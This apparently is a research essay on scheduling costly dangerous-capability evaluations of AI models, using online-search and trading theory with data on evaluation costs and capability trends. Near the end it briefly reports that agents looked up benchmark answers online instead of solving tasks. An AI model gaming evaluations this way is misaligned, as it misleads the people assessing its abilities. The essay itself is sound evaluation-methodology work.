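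Even the ECI's steady trend may hold only for public models. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to data on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but the unreleased models rule that out. An outside tester may therefore see steadier progress than the developer is making.

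METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. A tester whose only proxy was training compute would have missed the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

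### When the instrument reaches its ceiling

For the strongest models, nobody can say with much confidence whether growth per model has stayed within any given limit. The tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is 13 times the lower, so the interval is almost as wide as the whole running scale and covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee leaves open whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

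In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models' judgment lags behind; when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

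Marcus objects that the ceiling exists only because METR requires just 50% success, and that the same tasks would still challenge Mythos if the standard were 80% or 95%. This helps a tester who needs a proxy that keeps working, because a horizon at 80% success stays within the range of the tasks for longer. The 80% horizon is also a better measure of what a model can do reliably.

Data from real work show yet another level of capability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough interpolation suggests that task length at a given success rate doubled about twice in those seven months, which is close to METR's trend. But the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, months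 after Mythos had reached 16 hours on METR's suite.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a stronger conclusion from OpenAI's data. It argues that the length of real tasks AI can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both readings can be right because they use different success rates and periods. Neither shows how fast a dangerous skill will grow, and OpenAI's success rates ranged from 25% to 79% across types of research work within the company.

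### Choosing m and M

A tester can therefore assume that the frontier rises, and perhaps that growth per model has a rough limit, but can't assume any probabilities. The tester has to set the bounds m and M from that limited knowledge.

The running example uses 1 for both the current level and the fallback. In practice they differ, and the fallback can be much lower. If the fallback is worth half the current level, the best ratio for a divisible budget worsens from 2.38 to 2.83. The ratio is 3.28 if the fallback is worth a quarter of the current level, and 3.77 if there is no fallback. The two therefore need separate estimates.

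A current level near zero causes a worse problem. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which studies energy purchases, notes that the best guarantee for ordinary one-way trading grows without bound as the lowest price approaches zero. A benchmark on which today's models score near zero is therefore a poor basis for m, even if its tasks are the most relevant.

Errors that affect the whole scale do less harm. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error moves m, M and the triggers together, the competitive ratio stays the same, but the error still matters when a trigger has to correspond to a fixed level of danger.

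M should reflect the fastest growth that the tester finds credible. For a planning period t and a doubling time D,

$$M = m \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Doubling the pace of progress squares the range ratio. A year of four-month doublings gives a ratio of 8, while a year of two-month doublings gives 64. METR's findings at Anthropic make the higher figure hard to dismiss. The table shows what happens when a tester plans for one of these ratios and the other occurs.

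| Planned M | Highest level possible | Worst ratio, fixed trigger | Worst ratio, divisible budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 64 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 3.31 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 | 3.31 |

With a fixed trigger, setting M too low and setting it too high are equally bad relative to the best possible ratio. With a divisible budget, setting M too low is much worse, because the tester spends everything by level 8, before the climb ends. Setting it too high only makes the tester spend more slowly than necessary. A tester with several evaluations should therefore err on the high side when choosing M.

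However, M is not useful above the highest level the proxy can measure. If a suite can't distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 64-hour one, a trigger at 40 hours will never give a clear signal. The tester should either place the last trigger within the range the suite can measure or base the triggers on the horizon at 80% success.

Planning for a shorter period also makes M smaller. Over three months, doubling every four months gives a range ratio of only 1.7, and doubling every two months gives 2.8. The tester can then set new bounds each quarter from the latest models. But splitting the annual budget equally among quarters has the same weakness as a calendar schedule when progress stalls.

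## Using a forecast without depending on it

Apart from the upper limit M, the rules so far use no forecast of the path. But most testers have some idea how far capability will climb before they lose the chance to test, even if they don't trust it much. Computer scientists study this situation under the name *algorithms with predictions*. They look for rules that gain when the forecast is good without losing too much when it is badly wrong.

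For a single evaluation, the forecast is one number y, the predicted highest level that the path will reach before the chance to test ends. A rule's *consistency* is its competitive ratio when y is right, and its *robustness* is its competitive ratio when y may be wrong by any amount. Lower numbers are better for both. A rule is *smooth* if its ratio worsens gradually as the forecast error grows. The running example has levels from 1 to 16 and a fallback of 1, so the fixed trigger of 4 guarantees a ratio of 4 without a forecast. The figures for this example are again new calculations.

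### What trust costs

*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that two obvious ways of using a forecast work badly. The first is to set the trigger equal to the forecast. If the forecast is 16 and the path peaks at 15.9, the tester gets only the fallback and loses a factor of 15.9. The second is to set the trigger halfway between the forecast and 4. If the forecast is 3, the trigger is 3.5, and the tester misses the peak even though the forecast was right. This compromise leaves the consistency at 4 and worsens the robustness to 10.

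Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on what any deterministic rule can achieve. Suppose the forecast is M and the level climbs gradually. The rule acts at some level x. If the path ends just below x, the tester gets m, so a robustness of R requires x to be at most Rm. If the path instead continues to M, the forecast was right and the ratio is M/x, which is at least M/(Rm). The consistency C therefore satisfies

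$$C \times R \ge \frac{M}{m}$$

In the running example, a tester who insists on a robustness of 4 can't guarantee a consistency better than 4. Accepting a robustness of 8 allows a consistency of 2, and trusting the forecast completely gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 16. Each time the tester halves the loss under a correct forecast, the possible loss under a wrong one doubles.

Sun and colleagues designed a rule that reaches this limit. For a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 8, the trigger is 2 for forecasts below 2, 8/7 + 3y/7 for a forecast y from 2 up to 8, and 8 for higher forecasts.

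### When the forecast is slightly wrong

At a forecast of 8, the trigger jumps from about 4.57 to 8. If the path then peaks at 7.9, the tester misses the peak and loses a factor of 7.9, although the forecast was almost perfect. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call such a rule "brittle" because an arbitrarily small error can reduce its guarantee to the robustness bound. They show that this rule is brittle only for forecasts at or above the jump, and for those forecasts they lower the trigger by a random amount. One version draws the trigger between 2.9 and 8, but this worsens the guarantees from 2 and 8 to about 3.2 and 12.7, and they hold only on average.

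In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) removed the jump without random draws. They first identified every trigger that reaches the limit. With m = 1, the trigger must lie between C and R, and for forecasts above C it must also lie between y/C and y. A forecast of 8 therefore allows any trigger from 4 to 8. The original rule chooses 8, which leaves no margin for error.

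Their smooth rule sets the trigger at C for forecasts up to C, and above that uses a straight line:

$$\text{trigger}(y) = C + \frac{R-C}{M-C}\,(y-C)$$

In the running example, the trigger is 8/7 + 3y/7 for any forecast y from 2 to 16. A forecast of 8 gives a trigger of 4.57, so the tester loses a factor of only 1.73 on a gradual climb to 7.9. Consistency and robustness are still 2 and 8.

If the forecast is wrong by a factor of E in either direction, Benomar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

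$$\min\left(R,\; C\,E^{s}\right), \qquad s = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\ln M}{\ln C} - 2\right)$$

Here s is 2. They also prove that no rule on the limit can have a smaller exponent when R is at least $M^{2/3}$, or about 6.35 in the example. If forecasts are spread evenly within 10% of the true peak, the smooth rule earns at least about 45% of the best result on average, compared with 50% with perfect forecasts.

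The exact worst cases are often better than the bound. They also allow a comparison with a simpler method, which divides the forecast by a safety margin and keeps the trigger between 2 and 8. All four rules below have a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 8.

| Forecast wrong by at most a factor of | Original rule | Smooth rule | Forecast ÷ 1.41 | Forecast ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exactly right) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
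| 1.1 | 8 | 2.17 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 2.46 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1.67 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Dividing the forecast by 1.41 works best for a tester who is sure the forecast is right to within that factor, but the guarantee fails as soon as the error is larger. If the forecast is within a factor of 2, dividing it by 2 gives a worst-case guarantee at least as good as the fixed trigger's 4, though the fixed trigger can still do better on particular paths. The smooth rule does better when the forecast is much too low. For example, if the forecast is 4 and the path climbs to 16, the smooth rule loses a factor of 5.6, while dividing by 2 loses a factor of 8.

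Benomar and colleagues tested the original and smooth rules on Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024, with a range ratio of about 28. They drew random ten-week windows and made forecasts of varying quality by mixing each window's true maximum with the previous window's. They also replaced the window's last price, with 75% probability, by the lowest price in the data, to make a missed trigger costly. For each forecast quality, they took the worst result among 100 windows and averaged it over 50 repetitions.

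At their middle setting, the formulas give a consistency of 2.3 and a robustness of 12.2. Both rules achieved the consistency guarantee with perfect forecasts. As the forecasts got worse, the original rule's performance quickly fell to its robustness guarantee, while the smooth rule's declined more gradually. When the settings placed almost complete trust in the forecast, the two rules performed about equally. The artificial crash resembles a sudden loss of access, but the tests don't measure how accurate forecasts of AI capability are.

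### Forecasts and a larger budget

A tester with several evaluations can use a forecast with much less risk. Suppose the tester has four, accepts a robustness of 8 and receives a forecast of 16. One evaluation at level 8 is enough to protect against a fall, so the other three can wait for 16. If the forecast is right, the total is 8 + 48 = 56, compared with the best possible total of 64 in hindsight, for a ratio of 1.14. Lee and colleagues give the general limit for k-search and a rule that reaches it.

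For a divisible budget, the limit that Sun and colleagues prove follows from the threat-based policy. With m = 1, the tester must spend a fraction

$$s = \frac{1}{R}\ln\frac{M-1}{R-1}$$

on the way up to keep the ratio at R. These early hours, plus the fallback on the rest, are worth M/R. If the forecast of M is right, the tester can use the remaining fraction 1 − s at level M instead of leaving it for the fallback, which adds (M − 1)(1 − s). The best consistency is therefore

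$$C = \frac{M}{M/R + (M-1)(1-s)}$$

| Evaluations | Best consistency with a robustness of 4 | Best consistency with a robustness of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| Freely divisible budget | 1.23 | 1.03 |

These figures assume that values add up, which is generous when three evaluations test the same model at level 16. The best rules also depend heavily on the forecast being exact. With a divisible budget and a robustness of 8, the tester has spent only about 9% by level 15.9, so the ratio is 8 if the path peaks there. Benomar and Perchet recount a 2024 proof that every one-way trading rule with the best possible trade-off is brittle in this way. Unlike a rule for a divisible budget, a rule for a single evaluation can be smooth without losing consistency or robustness.

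A tester can give up some consistency to gain a margin for forecast error. With four evaluations and a forecast peak of 16, running the last three at level 12 instead of 16 worsens the ratio from 1.14 to 1.45 if the forecast is right, but keeps it at or below 1.45 for any peak from 12 to 16. For one-way trading, Elenter and colleagues went further and let the user specify how performance should decline as the forecast error grows.

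Another simple method is to split the budget, using one part to follow the forecast and the other to follow the usual cautious triggers. With two evaluations in each part, the consistency is 1.53 and the robustness is 5.35. The best rule with the same robustness has a better consistency of 1.32, but the split may still be worth choosing because people can easily understand it.

Mixing can work much worse when costs depend on the largest single commitment. In *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, an electricity buyer pays an extra charge based on the largest purchase in any period. If the buyer uses a fixed mixture of a cautious rule and the forecast's recommended purchases, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of periods. The buyer does better by following the forecast only while the accumulated cost of following it stays within a budget. An agency that must hire enough experts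 for its largest evaluation would face a similar charge.

### Choosing a trigger after seeing the forecast

Consistency and robustness cover every forecast a tester might receive, but the tester acts on only one. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) therefore measures both separately for each forecast value.

Suppose the forecast is 4. The smooth rule sets a trigger of 2.86, which gives a ratio of 1.4 if the forecast is right and up to 5.6 if it is wrong. A trigger of 4 is better in both cases, with ratios of 1 and up to 4. The smooth rule's overall guarantees are the best possible, but other forecasts determine them, so they don't reflect this avoidable loss. Li and colleagues measure the gain by multiplying the two ratios. At the setting of 2 and 8, their rule can halve the product that Sun and colleagues' rule gives for some forecasts.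 They also report better results in tests of trading on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility.

For any forecast y of at least 4 in the running example, the efficient triggers lie between 4 and y. A trigger of x gives a ratio of y/x if the forecast is right and at most x if it is wrong. With a forecast of 8, a trigger of 5 gives ratios of 1.6 and 5, while a trigger of 6 gives 1.33 and 6. A trigger below 4 makes both ratios worse. For forecasts below 4, a trigger of 4 keeps the worst ratio at 4, although the tester will miss the peak if the forecast is right. A cautious tester can therefore use a forecast to raise the trigger above 4, but never to lower it below 4.

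A single-number forecast doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Li and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for using forecasts that include their uncertainty. It weighs a rule's performance when the forecast is accurate against its worst-case performance. Li and colleagues also extend consistency to cover small forecast errors.

Suppose the forecaster expects a peak between 6 and 12 and is right with probability q. Any trigger x from 4 to 6 loses at most a factor of 12/x if the peak is in that interval, and at most x otherwise. If the tester minimises the weighted average of these two worst cases, the best trigger is

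$$x = \sqrt{\frac{12\,q}{1-q}}$$

within the limits of 4 and 6. A trigger above 6 could miss a peak inside the forecast interval.

| Chance that the interval is right | Trigger | Worst ratio if it is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% or less | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 4.24 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 65% | 4.72 | 2.54 | 4.72 |
| 70% | 5.29 | 2.27 | 5.29 |
| 75% or more | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The trigger thus rises from 4 to 6 as trust increases from just under 60% to 75%, and stays at 6 for any higher trust. This result assumes that the tester averages ratios. A tester who instead maximises the average guaranteed share of the best result should switch straight from 4 to 6 once q exceeds one-third. Averaging ratios gives more weight to disasters, which seems appropriate when a missed evaluation could hide a serious danger.

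### How much trust have capability forecasts earned?

Sun and colleagues tested a method that learns from experience how much to trust a forecast. The method sold one bitcoin in each of 250 weeks, using the previous week's highest price as the forecast. Excluding outliers, the ratio of the best result in hindsight to the result achieved reached about 1.25 with the learned level of trust and 1.35 with the rule that ignored forecasts. They have no theoretical guarantee for the learning method, and a capability tester will never have 250 comparable rounds to learn from.

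A shorter record can still help. If each forecast, past or future, is equally likely to have the largest error, the next error has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all n earlier ones. Three resolved forecasts that were all within a factor of 1.41 would justify 75% confidence that the next one will be too. That is just enough for the trigger of 6 in the example, since the interval from 6 to 12 extends by a factor of 1.41 on either side of about 8.5. Reaching 95% confidence would require nineteen such forecasts. They would also need to come from different periods, because a single change in the pace of AI progress can make every earlier forecast inaccurate.

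The growth rates reported so far don't meet that standard. A one-year forecast from METR's longer trend, fitted to data from 2019 to 2025, would have been too low by a factor of 2.4 if the later readings in 2026 are right, or by a factor of 5 if the fit since 2024 is right. Epoch AI's broader index was more predictable, but its zero point is arbitrary, so a tester can't convert its small error into a ratio.

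These comparisons are a poor substitute for a forecasting record, since whoever makes them can choose the trend after seeing the results. Resolved forecasts from a standing panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, would be better evidence because the panel commits to its numbers in advance. For each question, a tester should record the time between the forecast and the outcome, and the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. A panel's success at predicting benchmark scores would still be weak evidence of how well it can forecast a dangerous skill that no benchmark measures well.

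Forecasts are more trustworthy over shorter periods. A forecast based on METR's longer trend stays within a factor of 1.41 for about five months if the true doubling time is four months, but for only about eleven weeks if it is 89 days. A forecast also helps less over such periods, because capability has less time to grow. Even if capability could double every two months, the fixed trigger would guarantee a ratio of about 2.4 over five months.

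It also matters whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Suppose the longer trend leads to a forecast of 3.4 and the path peaks at 8. The smooth rule sets its trigger at 2.6 and loses a factor of 3.1, whereas a tester who ignored the forecast and used the trigger of 4 would lose only a factor of 2. If forecasts are usually too low, a tester can avoid this extra loss by letting them raise the trigger but never lower it.

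Even a perfect forecast of AI progress doesn't tell the tester when access will end. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects capability to grow sixteenfold at a steady rate over a year, but the developer withdraws access after six months. The highest level available for testing is then 4, so 16 was too high by a factor of 4 as a forecast of that level. A tester who had raised the trigger to 8 would get only the fallback. The tester therefore needs a separate estimate of how long access will last, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks is no evidence for that estimate. Without a firm agreement on access or a record of how often developers have withdrawn it, the tester has little reason to raise the trigger far above 4.

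## What a full evaluation costs and what cannot be undone

The rules so far take the price of an evaluation as given. In the classic problem, a trader sees each exchange rate for free, pays no fee to convert, and can divide the money as finely as they like. But a tester pays a fixed amount before a run produces anything useful, and often doesn't know the total until the run is over. The theory also treats every commitment as final, which is only partly true of testing. As before, the calculations on the running scale are new.

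### What published prices cover

The most detailed public figures are for *agents*, AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. Prices collected in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) show that harder tasks cost far more.

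| Evaluation | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | about $40,000 | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one attempt per task |
| PaperBench | about $9,500 | One agent reproducing 20 machine-learning papers, including grading |
| MLE-bench | about $5,500 | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions |
| GAIA | up to $2,829 | One agent on 165 tasks, before savings from caching |

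In PaperBench, the agent's model calls cost about $8,000 and an AI grader costs another $1,320. Because many groups can't afford the full evaluation, OpenAI also built a cheaper version that doesn't run the agent's code.

These prices cover a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Repeated attempts can change the results considerably. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

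A tester looking for a dangerous capability usually worries about missing a rare success, since one success in many attempts may be enough to cause harm. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in eight attempts is only 34%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 attempts. Running all of PaperBench 59 times would cost about $560,000.

Even the recorded prices can be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its token logs and found that they differed from the published costs by a factor of up to 11.7. The largest correction reduced a published cost of $489 to $42, because the published figure had incorrectly accounted for cached text, which providers bill at different rates.

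These prices don't cover a full evaluation in the sense used here, because they leave out most of the human work. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the job, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. One pass of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, costs between $140 and $840 in computing, but its human baseline required 71 attempts by experts at up to eight hours each, or as many as 568 hours in total. The baseline has to be paid for upfront, but later tests can reuse it, so the cost per model falls.

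Test material can be expensive too. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with twenty could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tests a model.

### Why frontier tests get more expensive

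*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the best models became larger and used longer chains of reasoning. Testers who have to evaluate the newest model therefore mostly face rising costs.

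Suppose a tester has enough money for four evaluations at today's price and runs one each quarter. If costs triple each year, the four would cost 6.3 times today's price for one, and the money would pay for two and almost all of a third. If costs grow eighteenfold each year, they would cost 16 times that price, and the money would pay for only two. This calculation may be too pessimistic for a full evaluation, since experts' fees don't grow that fast. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the coding benchmark's average cost across all models stayed roughly constant.

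The result also depends on how much compute the agent can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much more agents could do with increasing token budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. That increase equals 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller limit, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, testing only with the smaller limit would place the models about 13 months behind where the larger limit places them.

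The larger limit also made progress look faster. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that difference applied to the 4.7-month estimate, which covers a somewhat longer period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. A tester planning for one year would then set the range ratio M/m at about 17 instead of 6. So a tester who saves money by using the smaller limit may set M too low, which is the worse mistake when the budget is divisible.

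More computing doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. This is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI changed how many tokens an agent could use before the test stopped it, not how hard the model reasoned at each step. AISI also found that every model's score leveled off within its usual budget on a health benchmark, where an agent can't easily check its own work. A tester therefore has to find out which kinds of extra computing still raise the score for each model and skill. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

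AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the human completion time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. When costs rise with the level, each test should cost twice as much as the last, according to the online bidding results. At a constant price per token, the cheapest schedule would therefore test each time the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to 2.7.

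### Access measured in days

Evaluators need enough time with a model as well as money. Some told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation times from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, but a shared cap would cancel much of that gain.

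For example, a suite of 100 tasks, with eight attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt, can use 40 billion tokens. Suppose the connection allows one million tokens a minute. The suite would then take about 28 days. A tester with five days would have to drop most of the attempts or shorten them, which can make a strong model look weaker than it is.

Short windows can also make saving effort less useful. Under the threat-based policy, the tester holds back effort to spend at a higher level, but may be unable to spend all of it in a short window. Suppose each window has room for at most a quarter of the year's effort and only four models will appear. Even a tester with perfect hindsight would use every window fully, so there is nothing to gain from waiting. Saving makes sense again if more models appear than the budget can cover, or if the developer agrees to a longer window for its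 strongest model. A tester who expects several short windows should probably negotiate their length before worrying about triggers.

### A fixed cost for every run

Researchers have studied online search in which the trader pays to see each price, but the standard guarantees don't account for this expense. A fixed cost per run is a separate complication that reduces the benefit of splitting the budget.

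Suppose the tester has 1,000 hours, and the first 100 hours of each run go to set-up, such as connecting tools and learning how to get the best out of the model. Only the hours after that produce results. Hours the tester never commits are still worth 1 each, as before, because the hurried substitute needs no set-up. With perfect hindsight, the tester would set up once and spend the remaining 900 hours at the peak.

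The table gives the best guarantee when the tester divides the budget into equal runs, using the same balancing method as for k-search.

| Runs | No set-up | Set-up takes 10% of the budget per run | Set-up takes 20% per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 3.53 | 6.32 |
| One run at a random trigger (average) | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

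With two runs and 100 hours of set-up for each, the triggers are 3.67 and 7.23. If the value per hour climbs to 16, the tester uses 400 useful hours at each trigger, for a total value of about 4,360. With perfect hindsight, the tester would use 900 useful hours at 16, for a value of 14,400, so the ratio is 3.30.

With set-up at 10%, two runs are slightly better than three, and adding a fourth makes the result worse. The ratios for a single run fall slightly as set-up costs rise, but only because the tester with perfect hindsight also pays for set-up. A tester still gets fewer useful hours for the money.

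With fixed costs, dividing the budget finely is also no longer equivalent to drawing one trigger at random. With set-up at 10%, the best equal split guarantees only 3.30, while the random draw still averages 2.32 because it pays for set-up once. The random draw can still end with no test run, so a tester who can't take that risk should try to reduce the fixed cost instead. Kapoor and colleagues' shared software cut set-up for a benchmark from weeks to hours, and savings of that size would make a third and fourth run worthwhile again.

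### How far cheap checks stretch the budget

A tester can save money by screening models before a full evaluation, running fewer tasks, or stopping a run early. These methods work much better for ranking models than for ruling out a rare capability.

Benchmarks of fixed questions allow the largest savings. According to Hugging Face, one analysis of a large language-model benchmark found that it could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because a few questions often account for most of the differences between models. For agent benchmarks, the savings are only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long run with its own random variation. No general method yields savings on benchmarks that consist of training models.

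Screening can still help catch a threshold crossing. Suppose a quick check costs one-twentieth of a full evaluation and the tester has money for four full evaluations. The tester reserves three to follow up positive checks and spends the money for the fourth on checks. If the checks never miss a crossing, eight of them between levels 1 and 16 keep the overshoot below 1.41, compared with 2 for four full evaluations alone.

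More checks can reduce the overshoot, but they also make it more likely that false alarms will use up all three full evaluations before a crossing near the top of the range. If each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, this risk is about 3%. With twenty checks, the overshoot would stay below 1.15, but the risk would rise to 29%.

A missed crossing is more dangerous than a false alarm, and quick checks are likely to miss crossings systematically. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. The models AISI tested needed at least 30 million to complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A check limited to 2.5 million tokens would miss that ability however often the tester repeated it. The pass mark on a quick check should therefore be low enough to allow some false alarms, and the tester should occasionally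 compare its results with those of a large-budget run.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the ranking of agents. Predicting an agent's full score was much less reliable. The best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores, but only 65% when the test covered agents built on unfamiliar supporting software.

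That is a serious weakness for a threshold test, because the tester needs to know an agent's level of performance, not just its rank. The filter also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the most likely to reveal a new danger. On one science benchmark, only four tasks fell within the required range, so Ndzomga excluded that benchmark from the main results.

A shorter test also makes it harder to tell whether a model has set a new high, which is when the threat-based policy spends money. According to Srinivasan and Menzies, a standard statistical test on 48 tasks can't distinguish two agents unless their scores differ by at least 12.5 percentage points. By the same formula, halving the number of tasks doubles that gap to 25 points. They also found that testing only on medium-difficulty tasks underestimated the cost of a full run by 20%, so a tester who budgets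 from a shortened run could set the budget too low.

Judging by the same data, cheap tests may be better used to choose the supporting software for an expensive one. Srinivasan and Menzies tried successive halving, which spends a little on every candidate agent, drops the worse half, and spends more on the rest. On a software-repair benchmark, it met their target for choosing a competitive, affordable agent with 6.6% of the money needed to test every agent on every task. Saving that much depended on knowing the price of each task beforehand, and the method's advantage narrowed without that knowledge. A tester with three possible set-ups for a new model could use it before committing expert time to one of them.

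A tool that stops repeating tasks early can miss rare successes. The tool Pilditch describes guards against this by treating its uncertainty as five times wider when the success rate falls below 1%. The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, because even its weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. A tester looking for a capability that appears once in 200 attempts should rely on the tool's large savings only after seeing how the safeguard performs on comparable cases.

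*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead stops individual attempts early. It uses two classifiers trained on other agents' past behaviour, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, and ends a run when either is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this reduced the agents' steps by 13% to 26%. Between 89% and 97% of the predictions were correct, and an agent's score changed by only one or two percentage points on average.

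Their example of a predictable failure is an agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error. Most such agents do fail, but AISI's results suggest that newer models gain more from long runs, in which they can explore and fix mistakes. A classifier trained on older agents could end a run just before a stronger model recovers. For dangerous capabilities, it seems safer to stop a run early only when the classifier predicts success, and to let apparent failures use their full budget.

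Together, halving the number of tasks and cutting a fifth of the remaining steps would save 60% of the computing cost. If computing makes up half the price of a full evaluation, the total price falls by 30%, and a budget for four evaluations covers five. On the running scale, that reduces the worst overshoot from 2 to 1.74. This improvement is worthwhile, but much smaller than a hundredfold saving would bring.

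### What a tester can and can't undo

The search model's assumption of no recall fits some losses in testing but not others.

**Money** fits the assumption well, because testers pay the full cost of a run even if it fails, and they can't get it back. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after expensive tests that one agent set-up had leaked answers, and they had to discard its results. But the information from a successful run can be reused. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests of the same models. If they shared detailed logs, one group's spending would save money for the next. The trading problem has no counterpart to this saving.

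The assumption fails if a tester keeps a working copy of each model, because they can still test the best one after the path has peaked. If a late test is worth half as much as a timely one, waiting until the end and testing the best stored model loses at most a factor of 2, even on a path that later falls. The fixed trigger loses up to a factor of 4. Without stored copies, guaranteeing a factor of 2 would take three well-spaced evaluations, if only the highest level tested counts.

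Recall helps much less with a threshold crossing, because testing an old model cannot make the warning earlier, though it can show when the crossing happened. If a test finds the capability and the previous test didn't, the tester can evaluate the stored version halfway between them and keep halving the gap. Three such tests are enough to find the first dangerous version among seven stored ones, so the developer knows which versions need safeguards.

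A tester who wants recall needs the old software and either the model's exact weights or a promise from the developer to keep them running. The model's name isn't enough, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind a connection without notice, and that changes to a provider's interface broke several agent set-ups. Storing a model also doesn't make it much cheaper to test. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs for a given performance fall by about 30% a year, and the cost of testing a stored model falls only at that rate because its design stays the same.

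The search model doesn't account for the limited supply of secret test questions. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. Once answers have leaked or developers have trained on the questions, a high score is weak evidence of capability, and the tester can't make the questions secret again. The loss is greater than in the trading model, because one evaluation can reduce the value of all later ones.

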